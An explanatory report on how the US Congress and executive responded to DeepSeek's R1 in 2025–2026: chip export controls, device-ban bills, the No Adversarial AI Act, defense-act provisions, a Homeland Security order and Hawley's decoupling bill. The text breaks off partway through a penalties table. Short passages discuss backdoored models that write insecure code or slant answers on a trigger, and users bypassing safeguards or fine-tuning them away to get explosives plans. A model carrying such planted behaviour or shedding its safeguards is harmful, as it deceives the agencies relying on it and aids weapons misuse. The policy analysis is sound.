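# How the US Congress reacted to DeepSeek in early 2025

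## DeepSeek's January 2025 release and the rules already in force

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese artificial-intelligence company owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1, a language model that handled mathematics and programming problems about as well as the best American models then available. Its chatbot became the most downloaded app in the United States, and on 27 January the American chipmaker Nvidia lost more market value than any US company had ever lost in a day. Within days members of the US Congress were writing bills and letters about DeepSeek, and hearings and an investigation followed. Much of what they proposed built on existing US rules, including limits since 2022 on the chips that American companies may sell to China and a law passed that year banning the Chinese-owned video app TikTok from federal devices.

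### From V3 to the market fall

DeepSeek built R1 from V3, a model it released in December 2024. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) rated V3 roughly level with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading general-purpose models of OpenAI and Anthropic, and put V3's training cost at $5.576 million. People often attribute this figure to R1, but it covers only V3's official training run, at an assumed rental price for the chips, and excludes earlier research. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, compares it with estimates of $50 million to $100 million for OpenAI's older GPT-4.

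R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before answering. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained it to do this. The engineers gave V3's base version questions whose answers a computer could check. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and the training rewarded those that reached the right answer in the required format. The engineers used no worked examples written by people to train this first version, R1-Zero. During training, its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human contestants. But its output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added conversational examples and further rounds of training. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition and outranked about 96% of contestants on Codeforces, a site for programming contests.

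*LLMs4All* places R1's reasoning on a par with that of o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of the time. DeepSeek was more guarded in places, reporting that R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator and had not improved greatly on V3 at software engineering. R1 was close to the best American models on problems with checkable answers. That is a narrower achievement than catching up with American AI, but it was enough to surprise people in early 2025.

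The public encountered R1 mostly through DeepSeek's free chatbot, which was the country's most downloaded app by early February, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2025). On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing $589 billion of the company's value, according to The Edge Singapore. The previous record for a one-day loss, also Nvidia's, was about $279 billion in September 2024. The Nasdaq 100 index lost nearly 3% that day. Nvidia sells most of the chips on which American companies train their models. If DeepSeek really had matched those models using about 2,000 deliberately weakened chips, Nvidia's customers might need fewer of its expensive ones. That inference may or may not have been sound, but the $589 billion loss gave Congress a measure of DeepSeek's impact that members could understand without a technical explanation.

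### Where the user's data goes

"DeepSeek" can mean the company, its app or its models, and a rule aimed at one of these might not apply to the others, a distinction that matters most for data.

DeepSeek receives whatever users type into its app or website and, according to its privacy policy as quoted by BGR, stores the data it collects on servers in the People's Republic of China. *International regulators probe how DeepSeek is using data* (Michigan Public, 2025) reports that this data includes chat histories, device types, IP addresses and keystroke patterns. ChatGPT and other American services collect a similar amount, so DeepSeek differs chiefly in where the data is stored and which government can demand it.

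DeepSeek also sells access through a programming interface (an API), which lets another company's software send questions to the model and receive answers. The model still runs on DeepSeek's computers. A privacy specialist quoted in Jitterbit's *Experts urge caution over using DeepSeek AI chatbot because of China links* described DeepSeek as a shared cloud service run in China, which fits both the API and the app. Users may be less likely to know they are using DeepSeek through the API, since the product can carry another company's name.

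DeepSeek published the weights of V3 and R1 for anyone to download. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and together with some software they are the model. A person or company that runs them on its own machines sends DeepSeek nothing, as BGR and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese-made DeepSeek AI model records extensive online user data* point out. If an American cloud provider hosts the model, the prompts go to that provider. The full R1 has 671 billion parameters and is far too large for an ordinary laptop, but DeepSeek also released smaller models that it had trained on R1's outputs, a technique called distillation. Running the weights locally removes the worry about data flowing to China, but the downloaded model could still give censored answers or contain hidden flaws.

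### The chip controls of 2022 and 2023

Export controls forbid the sale of certain goods or technology abroad, or require a licence for it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes them, imposed its first broad controls on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022. They were meant to hold back Chinese military AI by cutting off China's supply of advanced chips and the tools for making them, according to *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* (2023) from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

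One of the limits was on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, set at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 and H100 were over it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) records that Nvidia responded with two versions for the Chinese market, the A800 and the H800, and cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. Chinese firms could buy these versions without a licence.

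A slower link between chips is a handicap for training, the process of building a model from data. Training a large model spreads the work over thousands of chips that must keep exchanging partial results, and a slower link leaves them idle for longer while they wait. Engineering can recover some of that lost time. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, and a good part of the V3 report describes ways to let the chips calculate and communicate at once, which nearly eliminates the waiting.

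The Commerce Department had concluded by 2023 that the permitted chips could train models nearly as well as the forbidden ones. On 17 October 2023 it issued new rules based on a chip's total processing performance, a measure of raw computing power, and its performance density, which relates that power to the chip's size. A slower link no longer exempted a chip, so the H800 fell under the controls. For most of 2023, therefore, a Chinese company did not need US government permission to buy the chip that DeepSeek later used for V3. In a February 2025 letter, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley treated this interval as the central failure.

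Nvidia adjusted again in November 2023, announcing the H20, a cut-down H100 with fewer processing cores but fast, high-bandwidth memory. The Congressional Research Service describes it as a chip optimized for inference, the running of a finished model to answer users. Inference needs less calculation than training, but memory speed matters a great deal because the chip must repeatedly fetch the model's weights from memory as it generates an answer. The 2023 thresholds measured calculation, and the H20 fell below them, so Nvidia could still sell it to China without a licence when R1 came out.

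Reasoning models made that gap matter more than the rule's drafters probably expected. R1 may write thousands of words of working to answer a single hard question, all of which is inference. Its training also relied on inference, because the model had to generate 16 attempts at each question before the software could reward any of them, and each attempt could run to tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments in which such models read and write). A chip that is good at inference is therefore also useful for part of the training of a model like R1.

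### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration added another set of controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, took effect on 13 January. China already faced strict controls, and the new rule applied mostly to other countries, to stop Chinese companies from obtaining chips through them or renting computing power there.

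The rule sorted the world into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners could trade advanced chips freely. Most countries were in the middle group and faced caps. China, Russia and North Korea were in the last group, for which officials would deny licences by default. According to the fact sheet from the White House (2025), the ordinary cap for a middle-group country was the equivalent of 50,000 advanced chips, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement on export controls and security. Orders of up to roughly 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count toward the cap. Companies that met security standards could apply for larger allowances, up to 320,000 chips over two years for a firm based in a middle-group country.

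The rule also restricted the export of model weights for the first time, but only for closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It did not cover openly published weights, and it could not have applied to DeepSeek's, which a Chinese company had already put online.

Exporters did not have to comply with the rule until 15 May 2025. It was therefore law but did not yet constrain anyone while Congress was arguing about DeepSeek, and members who wanted it stronger were defending an untested rule. It was never tested, because in May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, told its enforcement staff to ignore it and promised a replacement (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025).

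### The TikTok law and the way a bill becomes one

Members of Congress who worried more about the DeepSeek app than about chips could copy an existing device ban, a measure that bars an app from government devices. The U.S. Senate's two-page *No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2022) gave the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, 60 days to write standards for removing TikTok from federal information technology, along with any successor from its Chinese owner ByteDance. It allowed exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. Private citizens could still use TikTok.

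*“No TikTok on Government Devices” Implementation Guidance* (Young, 2023), a memorandum, gave agencies 30 days to delete TikTok from their equipment and block traffic to it. The ban also covered equipment that contractors had to use under a federal contract. An agency head could approve exceptions for particular programs, for up to a year at a time, but not for a whole agency. Agencies that saw a substantial risk in another application were to report it to the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body. An agency concerned about DeepSeek in January 2025 could therefore report it without a new law, though this was a slower and less certain way to restrict the app than banning it by name.

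The way this short text became law is a fair guide to what the DeepSeek bills would face. A member introduces a bill, and the House or Senate refers it to the committee that handles the subject. The committee may hold a hearing, amend the text and vote to send it to the full chamber. Both chambers must pass identical wording, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. Most bills never leave committee, because chairs take up only a few of the thousands introduced, and floor time is short. Bills that have not passed when a two-year Congress ends expire, so those from early 2025 have until 3 January 2027.

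The TikTok ban nearly failed too. The Senate passed an almost identical bill, S. 3455, in the Congress of 2019–2020, but it never became law. The Senate passed the second version on 14 December 2022. Congress then put it into a huge spending package, Good Morning America reported. Members had to pass the package to keep the government funded. For a small and popular measure, being attached to a bill like this can matter more than winning the argument.

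In January 2026 TikTok's American service passed to a joint venture in which ByteDance kept 19.9%. In July the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded, in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), that the 2022 law reached only apps from a company that ByteDance controls, and so no longer covered TikTok in the United States. In August Vought (2026), in *Rescission of M-23-13*, withdrew the guidance and allowed the app back on government devices. A ban that names one company, as this template did, can therefore lapse when ownership changes, without a vote in Congress.

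### Racing and two kinds of scrutiny

These older rules already have conflicting aims, which three terms help distinguish. Racing is policy meant to keep or widen a national lead in AI, either by speeding up domestic development or by slowing a rival's. Refusing to sell H800s to Chinese companies is a clear example.

Scrutiny of Chinese AI products concerns harms that arise because a system is Chinese, such as data collection, censorship or hidden flaws. One example is removing the DeepSeek app from a federal employee's phone because it sends text to China. Switching the employee to an American chatbot would remove that concern.

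The switch would not help with scrutiny of advanced AI itself, which concerns harms that a capable system could cause through misuse or loss of human control, regardless of who built it. In their paper on R1, for example, DeepSeek's engineers warned that a user who bypassed the model's safeguards could obtain plans for making explosives, that better reasoning made such plans more workable, and that anyone with the weights could remove the protections through further training. This scrutiny could include a requirement to test powerful models for that danger before release, whether they were built in California or Hangzhou.

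Real measures mix these motives. The AI Diffusion Rule aimed to preserve an American lead, but its preamble also warned that advanced models could help non-experts build chemical or biological weapons. On 6 February 2025, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood proposed banning DeepSeek from government devices. LaHood defended the ban by appealing to a "technology race" that the United States must not lose (Brown, 2025, *House lawmakers propose DeepSeek ban on U.S. government devices*). Banning an app from government devices does very little to win such a race, so a sponsor's rhetoric is a poor guide to which kind of policy a bill contains.

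## The case for keeping DeepSeek off government devices

Banning DeepSeek from government devices was the easiest response to draft and to defend. The wording could come from the TikTok law, and federal employees who lost DeepSeek could switch to another chatbot right away. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, announced their bill on 6 February 2025, ten days after the market fall, and introduced it the next day. Both sat on the House Intelligence Committee, and in the previous Congress LaHood had chaired its subcommittee on the National Security Agency and cybersecurity, with Gottheimer as the senior Democrat.

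### What the sponsors argued

The sponsors argued that DeepSeek posed an espionage risk. Josh Gottheimer's office (2025) said in *Gottheimer, LaHood Introduce New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Americans from DeepSeek* that Americans were giving DeepSeek contracts, financial records and other sensitive documents. Researchers had just reported code in DeepSeek's product that could send user data to China Mobile, a state-owned carrier that the Federal Communications Commission has barred from the United States. Gottheimer took this as evidence that the Chinese Communist Party was already stealing Americans' data, called it "a five alarm national security fire" and compared it with TikTok. LaHood said the bill would remove the app from federal workers' phones and close the back doors that DeepSeek hoped to use.

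Gottheimer claimed more than the finding supported, because code that could send data to China Mobile does not establish that anyone in the Chinese government had read it. But the ban is justified without such proof. Under its own privacy policy, DeepSeek stores users' data on servers in China, where the authorities have wide powers to demand it from companies. An employer that doesn't want its staff's drafts stored there has reason enough to block the app, and loses very little by doing so.

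The sponsors' concerns about the public's data give less support to a ban limited to government devices. Most of the contracts and financial records they worried about belong to private people and businesses, which the bill would not protect. A law firm whose staff pasted a client's contract into DeepSeek would be just as exposed after the bill became law.

### The House and Senate texts

The *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025), H.R. 1121, had 17 cosponsors, six Republicans and eleven Democrats. They included John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the chairman and senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. That committee investigates and makes recommendations but cannot send bills to the floor. The House referred the bill to its Committee on Oversight and Government Reform.

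The bill defines a "covered application" as the DeepSeek application, or a successor app or service from High-Flyer or a company it owns. That clearly includes the chatbot on a phone. The definition does not mention models or weights, and it is unclear whether "the DeepSeek application" includes DeepSeek's API. The drafters seem to have had a phone app in mind, as the drafters of the TikTok law did.

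The bill would give the Office of Management and Budget 60 days after enactment to write standards requiring agencies to remove the application. The office would consult the General Services Administration, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Defense on the standards. The bill sets no deadline for the removal. For TikTok, that deadline came from the standards, which gave agencies 30 days.

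The standards would have to allow exceptions for law enforcement, national security activities and security researchers, and an agency using an exception would have to document how it was reducing the risk. There would be no exception for an agency that found DeepSeek useful or had built an important service on it. The ban would cover every executive agency, including the Pentagon, but not Congress, the courts or anyone's private phone.

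Senators Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, and Jon Husted and Pete Ricketts, Republicans of Ohio and Nebraska, introduced the Senate's *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025), S. 765, on 27 February. The Senate sent it to the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. The bill differs from the House version by a word or two, with no change in effect, so the two chambers would have had no differences of substance to settle.

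### From one company to four countries

A law that named only DeepSeek would not cover later Chinese models. On 25 June 2025 Moolenaar introduced a broader bill in the House, the *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025), or H.R. 4142. Senators Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, sponsored the Senate version. The bill would apply to AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the law firm Akin's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act* (2025).

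The Federal Acquisition Security Council, the interagency body to which agencies already reported risky suppliers, would have 60 days to list AI that a foreign adversary had produced or developed. The Office of Management and Budget would publish the list within 180 days of enactment, and the council would update it at least every 180 days after that, according to the summary in Congress Docket's *To protect the United States Government from foreign adversary AI*.

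To get a product off the list, its owner would have to certify that no foreign adversary had produced or developed it and supply supporting information for the council to review. Safety is not a ground for removal, so DeepSeek could fix every flaw researchers found in a model and pass any test an American agency set, and the model would stay on the list because it would still be Chinese. The bill is a clear case of scrutiny of Chinese AI products, since an American model with the same flaws would never be listed.

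The bill's effect on listed products is less certain than its supporters have suggested. Digital Policy Alert's *No Adversarial AI Act (HR 4142) was introduced to House of Representatives* (2025) describes a prohibition on buying or using them, and the relevant section has "Prohibition" in its heading. But the operative text, as reproduced by Congress.wiki, requires the head of an agency to "review and consider" listed AI for exclusion and removal within 90 days of enactment. An agency head could consider removing a model, decide to keep it and claim to have complied. However, the same sentence allows approved exceptions, which would have little purpose if agencies could keep whatever they liked. The sponsors probably meant to write a ban with exceptions but wrote a weaker requirement.

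The timetable also has an odd gap, because agencies would have to finish their review by day 90 but the public list need not appear until day 180. An agency could work from the council's unpublished version, but a contractor might not learn that its product was on the list until a customer cancelled.

LegisTrack's *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) lists broader exceptions than those in the DeepSeek bills, covering research, training and testing, counterterrorism, and the protection of critical mission functions. An agency using an exception would have to give written notice. The mission exception matters most because it would let an agency keep a Chinese model that an important service depended on.

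A bill from the year before R1, the *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions Act of 2024*, would have required officials to list AI products that used a "foreign person of concern's" software or ran on its chips, according to the copy in AGORA. Another bill in the current Congress, the *Securing Federal Devices from Chinese Applications Act*, would keep all Chinese applications, not just AI, off federal devices, except for controlled research or intelligence work.

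### Models that run on American servers

The argument about keeping data out of China is strong for DeepSeek's app and API, but it doesn't apply to R1's downloaded weights, since an agency can run them without sending DeepSeek anything. The agency's network staff can confirm this by monitoring the machine's traffic or disconnecting it from the internet. On this view, a ban that covers the weights deprives an agency of a cheap and capable model without keeping any more data out of China.

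Supporters of a wider ban reply that the model itself may be unsafe wherever it runs. When the Department of Homeland Security later adopted this position, it warned that DeepSeek's models might contain malware or other vulnerabilities. "Malware" is a slightly misleading word because a model's weights are only numbers and cannot open a network connection. The software that comes with them could, and so could executable code carried in some older file formats for storing weights. Agencies already know how to check downloaded software for malicious code.

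A flaw that DeepSeek had trained into the model would be harder to find. The model might write subtly insecure code or slant its answers about Taiwan, and might do so only when a particular subject or phrase came up. Nobody can reliably detect such behavior by inspecting the weights, and testers will miss it if they never try the right prompt. The risk depends on how an agency uses the model. If it uses R1 to sort letters by topic, some letters may be mis-sorted. The risk is much greater if it lets R1 write software for a payment system, or gives it access to staff email and the ability to act on what it finds.

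Models from any country can have hidden flaws, and outsiders can test open weights like DeepSeek's for as long as they like, which they cannot do with the private weights of a commercial American model. The case for treating DeepSeek differently therefore rests on motive. A Chinese company might face pressure from its government to plant a flaw, and an American company is much less likely to face that pressure. The federal government has long applied this principle when buying equipment. *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (Inside Global Tech, 2025) likened the worries about DeepSeek to those behind the federal purchasing rule against equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Officials can apply such a rule without first finding a back door in a particular router.

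That is a reasonable way to choose suppliers, but it is a judgment about whom to trust and does not establish whether R1 contains anything harmful. Anyone who wants to remove the model's weights as well as the app has to make that judgment. Gottheimer and LaHood did not, because their bill concerned an app that sends text to China.

### The early bans and the defense act

Some federal agencies and states restricted DeepSeek before Congress could act. The Navy told its personnel in late January 2025 not to use it. Texas banned it from state devices at the end of that month, and New York and Virginia did the same in February. The Commerce Department also blocked it. These bans did not require a new law, because an agency can decide what its staff may install on its equipment. But each ban covered only the agency or state that issued it, so one department's ban did not stop a contractor from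 selling a DeepSeek product to another department.

The first federal statute against DeepSeek was part of the annual defense authorization act. Congress passes this act nearly every year, so members attach measures to it that would struggle to pass alone, much as they attached the TikTok ban to the 2022 spending package. In August 2025 Krishnamoorthi tried to add the whole No Adversarial AI Act to the defense act through an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8*. The version that became law in December 2025 was narrower, with two provisions on DeepSeek.

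The more powerful ban is in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*. It gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to require the removal of "covered artificial intelligence" from the department's systems and devices. The term includes any AI developed by DeepSeek, High-Flyer, or an entity that High-Flyer owns, funds, supports or holds at least 20% of. This wording fixes two weaknesses in H.R. 1121. The bill refers to an application, while Section 1532 refers to artificial intelligence, which includes the weights. Section 1532 also names DeepSeek as the developer regardless of who owns the company, so a sale like TikTok's would not end the ban.

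Section 1532 also forbids contractors to use DeepSeek's AI in performing a Defense Department contract, even on their own devices. For example, an engineer at a shipbuilder would break the rule by asking R1 to tidy up code for a Navy project on a company computer. Freshfields, a law firm, warned contractors that they would have to look into the origins and ownership of the AI they use. The Secretary may grant waivers case by case for research, testing, military operations such as counterterrorism, and mission-critical functions, much the same list as in the No Adversarial AI Act.

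For other companies from the four adversary countries, section 1532 requires the Secretary only to "consider" issuing guidance to remove their AI where it poses a risk to national security. The act does not ban those systems outright, although the summary in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) gives the impression that it does. Moolenaar's and Gottheimer's bills differ on whether to ban a company or a country's whole industry. Congress chose to ban the company and let the Pentagon decide what to do about the others.

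The other provision, AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to write standards for removing DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' national security systems, including those that contractors run for them. It returns to the older wording, "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service", so its effect on downloaded weights is as doubtful as H.R. 1121's.

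The same act also addresses the danger of hidden flaws regardless of a model's nationality. According to the Congressional Research Service, section 1512 calls for a security policy for all AI the Defense Department uses, covering tampered training data among other risks, and section 1533 sets up a team to write standards for testing models. The argument for excluding a model by origin will weaken if those tests prove good at finding planted behaviour, but no one can promise that yet.

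### The Homeland Security order

Civilian agencies could decide for themselves whether to use DeepSeek until the summer of 2026, when Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, ordered them to stop buying its products and remove those they had. The order is dated 24 July, though *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) dates Mullin's accompanying letter to 26 June. The public learned of the order only on 20 October, when the department published a notice in the Federal Register.

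Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of the order, which required agencies to immediately remove DeepSeek products from their systems, approved product lists and online purchasing sites. The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", a phrase with no counterpart in H.R. 1121. It exempts national security systems and the compartmented systems that hold the most sensitive intelligence. Private citizens and businesses may still use DeepSeek, as The Korea Times noted in *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

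Mullin gave much the same reasons as Gottheimer and LaHood had 17 months earlier. DeepSeek keeps its servers in China, Chinese law gives the intelligence services broad access to them, and prompts from federal employees could yield useful intelligence about Americans or government programs. He also cited possible malware in the models and a security firm's findings of serious flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Johnson pointed out that some of these concerns, such as the collection of personal data and the risk of putting sensitive text into a prompt, also apply to American chatbots. DeepSeek differs in keeping its servers in China, which is a reason to avoid its app and API. The order's only argument against the weights is that they "may" contain something harmful.

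An agency that wanted to keep a DeepSeek product had 60 days after the order was issued to ask CISA for an exception, with a "compelling justification" such as harm to a mission-critical function. Counting from 24 July, that window closed on 22 September, four weeks before the public notice. Agencies presumably had the order by then, but their suppliers may not have. The notice does not explain how to count the 60 days.

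Finding all the affected products will be difficult. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) identifies third-party implementations as the main problem. A program built on R1 may not show which model it uses, so an agency may have to rely on its suppliers to disclose it.

### Why the executive did not need the 2025 bills

Mullin acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, in which Congress gave the executive branch the power to exclude risky suppliers. *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (Morgan Lewis, 2025) describes the procedure. The Federal Acquisition Security Council studies a supplier and makes a recommendation, which any of three officials can then turn into an order: the Secretary of Homeland Security for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence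 for the intelligence agencies. The exemptions in Mullin's order follow from this division of authority, since the other two officials are responsible for the classified systems.

Under the law's definitions, the order could also reach a contractor's product. The federal regulations on eCFR define a "source" as a supplier or potential supplier "at any tier". A company that sells nothing directly to the government can still be a source if its work is part of something the government buys, as DeepSeek's is in a tool built on R1.

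The first public order under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act came in September 2025, nearly seven years after the law passed, when the Director of National Intelligence's office excluded Acronis, a maker of backup and security software. The order barred contractors from supplying Acronis products to the agencies concerned under new or modified contracts, according to *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (Inside Government Contracts, 2025). With no public order yet issued in February 2025, the members who wrote H.R. 1121 could reasonably have doubted that the executive would use this power against DeepSeek. It did not do so until the middle of 2026.

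Moolenaar's committee investigated DeepSeek in 2025. The investigation led to no statute, but it supplied evidence for an executive ban. Homeland Security cited a House select committee report among its sources for the order.

### One contractor's tool under each text

Suppose the Department of Labor pays a contractor for a program that sorts and summarizes public comments on proposed rules. The contractor has downloaded R1, adapted it and put it on servers in Virginia, so DeepSeek receives nothing. A cheaper version might send each comment to DeepSeek's API in China. The measures treat the two versions as follows.

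| Measure | Status in December 2026 | R1 on servers in Virginia | DeepSeek's API |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 1121 and S. 765 | Not law | Probably stays | Depends on the standards |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Not law | Labor may have to consider removal | Labor must consider removal |
| Defense act, section 1532 | In force for the Defense Department | No effect on Labor; the Army would have to remove it | Same |
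| Defense act, section 6604 | In force for intelligence agencies | No effect on Labor; unclear for an intelligence agency | No effect on Labor; an intelligence agency would probably have to remove it |
| Homeland Security order | In force for civilian agencies | Must go, unless CISA grants an exception | Must go, unless CISA grants an exception |

H.R. 1121 probably does not ban the Virginia version, because the contractor, not High-Flyer, developed and provides the program. Officials writing the standards might read "the DeepSeek application" broadly enough to cover any product containing R1, but the wording offers little support for that. The API version is less clear because DeepSeek does provide that service, but the bill bans services only as "successors" to the application, and the API already existed when the sponsors wrote the bill.

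Under the No Adversarial AI Act, R1 would almost certainly be on the council's list. But the duty to review applies to AI "provided by" a listed foreign entity, and in the Virginia version the Labor Department's provider is an American contractor. If the department concluded that the program had to be removed, it could try to use the exception for mission-critical functions, though summarizing comments might not qualify.

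Mullin's order removes most of this doubt, since the contractor clearly used DeepSeek's model to develop the program, but some cases remain uncertain. A program built on one of DeepSeek's smaller distilled models, some of which began as Meta's Llama, would presumably have to be removed too. A company that had only borrowed a training method from DeepSeek's papers would presumably be safe, but "developed using DeepSeek implementations" is loose enough that its lawyers might want to check.

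The order therefore bans both the version that keeps every comment in Virginia and the version that sends them to China. Under Gottheimer and LaHood's bill, whether a version was banned would probably have depended on where the data was kept.

### What the pending bills would still change

As of June 2026, Congress Docket's *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025) lists no action on H.R. 1121 after its referral to committee on the day it was introduced. The defense act and Mullin's order now cover most of what the bill would have, and they go further on contractors. Passing the bill would mainly make the civilian ban more durable, because a later secretary could withdraw Mullin's order, whereas repealing a statute would take another act of Congress.

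The No Adversarial AI Act would change more. Mullin's order names only DeepSeek, but Johnson noted that officials have similar worries about other Chinese developers of open-weight models, including Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, and Alibaba, the maker of Qwen. If the Department of Labor's contractor replaced R1 with Qwen, the order would not prohibit the switch, even though the same concerns about hidden flaws would apply. The 2018 law would require the council and the secretary to start again with Alibaba.

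Moolenaar welcomed the order on 19 October 2026 in the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). He said that his bill, "if passed", would build on it by banning all foreign-adversary models from federal systems. The bill will expire with this Congress on 3 January 2027 unless it passes. The defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027 is the obvious one to attach it to. The committee drafts of that bill include provisions on AI procurement and on adversaries' AI capabilities, according to LawAI, a legal research institute.

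## The case for criminal penalties on AI ties with China

A device ban leaves private citizens free to use DeepSeek at home, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wanted a law that would cover them too. On 29 January 2025, two days after the market fall, he introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 321. The bill would decouple the two countries in AI by cutting nearly all their trade, investment and research ties in the field. News outlets soon reported that Americans could go to prison for 20 years for downloading DeepSeek. The bill allows this only for a willful violation, and its ban on joint research carries no prison term.

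### Hawley's argument

Hawley argued that Americans were helping to pay for China's progress. In *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), a statement from his office, he warned that China would use the money and data flowing into its AI against the United States, and he called for cutting China off from "American ingenuity". Latin Times (2025) reported that he asked on X why the United States was letting companies like Microsoft help China develop DeepSeek. He did not specify in the post what help he meant.

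The bill covers AI technology in general. Fox News' *DeepSeek fallout* contrasted this with measures that name particular entities, which had prompted China to look for loopholes through other companies. Nvidia's H800, a chip designed around export thresholds, gives this argument some support, because a rule with no list or threshold leaves nothing to design around. But such a rule also provides no way to tell dangerous transactions from trivial ones.

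Hawley's argument works best for investment and the app, but badly for R1's weights. An American who downloads the weights sends DeepSeek neither money nor data and gets an expensive model for free, so any subsidy would run from China to the United States. Someone could still defend a ban on importing the weights by pointing to hidden flaws or the risk that American companies might come to depend on Chinese models, but Hawley made neither argument in his statement.

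### What the bill would ban

Hawley's office said the bill would ban trade in AI technology with China, research by American companies in China or with Chinese companies, and investment by American companies in Chinese AI. The bill's text is broader than this summary on trade and research, but narrower on investment.

The trade bans would begin 180 days after enactment. Nobody could import AI technology or intellectual property that came from China, or export any to China. The bill defines both as anything that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities. Technology includes chips, hard drives, operating systems and cloud computing, and intellectual property includes any work under copyright. Language models learn from books, so on a literal reading the import ban would cover a novel from a Shanghai publisher. A court would be very unlikely to accept that reading, but the bill has no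 limit that excludes it, so the judge would have to supply one.

The definition of AI is just as loose, covering software that uses computation to "collect data or observations, or otherwise interact with humans". Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, pointed out that this includes search engines, weather models and effectively all software. Both work at the University of California, Berkeley, and Gupta also held a post at the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit.

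The research ban would add a chapter to the federal criminal code. It would bar any "United States person", which includes citizens, permanent residents, companies and universities, from intentionally doing AI research or development inside China, or with or for an "entity of concern". That term covers every Chinese university, laboratory and company, even those with no military link. The ban would also cover work with a Chinese national employed by one of them. It would not apply on the basis of nationality alone, so an American professor could still work with a Chinese citizen whose only employer was Stanford.

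A companion offense covers intentionally transferring "information relating to research" within China, or directly to or from China or an entity of concern. Receiving information could be a crime as well as sending it. Both research offenses would apply from the day the president signed the bill, with no time to wind down existing projects.

The investment ban, by contrast, would start after a year and has a second condition that Hawley's summary leaves out. Americans could not knowingly hold an interest in a Chinese entity, or lend to it, if it worked on AI and also helped the Chinese military use civilian technology, helped develop surveillance, or was "implicated in human rights abuses". They could still hold shares in a Chinese AI company with none of those links, so this is not the blanket ban on AI investment that Gupta and Reddie called it, but they were right that the bill never defines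 the human rights test. The ban also covers interests held through "any chain of ownership", so an index fund might count if the saver knew what was in it.

The drafting shows signs of haste. The investment ban applies to a "Chinese entity of concern", which the bill says is defined in the new criminal chapter, but that chapter defines only an "entity of concern". A defendant's lawyer would certainly raise the discrepancy, though a court could probably resolve it.

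### Where the 20 years come from

The bill's import and export bans have no prison term of their own. Violators would face the penalties of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which appear in the U.S. Code's *Penalties*. That law reserves prison for people who act willfully, which courts generally take to mean that they knew their conduct was illegal. 404 Media's *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek* described the risk as falling on anyone who "knowingly" downloads a Chinese model, which is a somewhat lower standard. The 2018 law's civil fines, which would also apply under the bill, do not require willfulness.

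Violating the investment ban could also lead to prison, though press reports paid less attention to this. The ban uses the penalties in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most US sanctions. The copy of the act on OpenJurist lists the same 20-year maximum for willful violations.

| Ban | Start | Longest prison term | Largest fines | Source of the penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
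| Imports and exports | 180 days after enactment | 20 years, if willful | Criminal: $1 million. Civil: $300,000 or twice the transaction, whichever is greater | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 |
| Research and transfers of research | On enactment | None | $1 million for an individual, $100 million for an organization | S. 321 itself |
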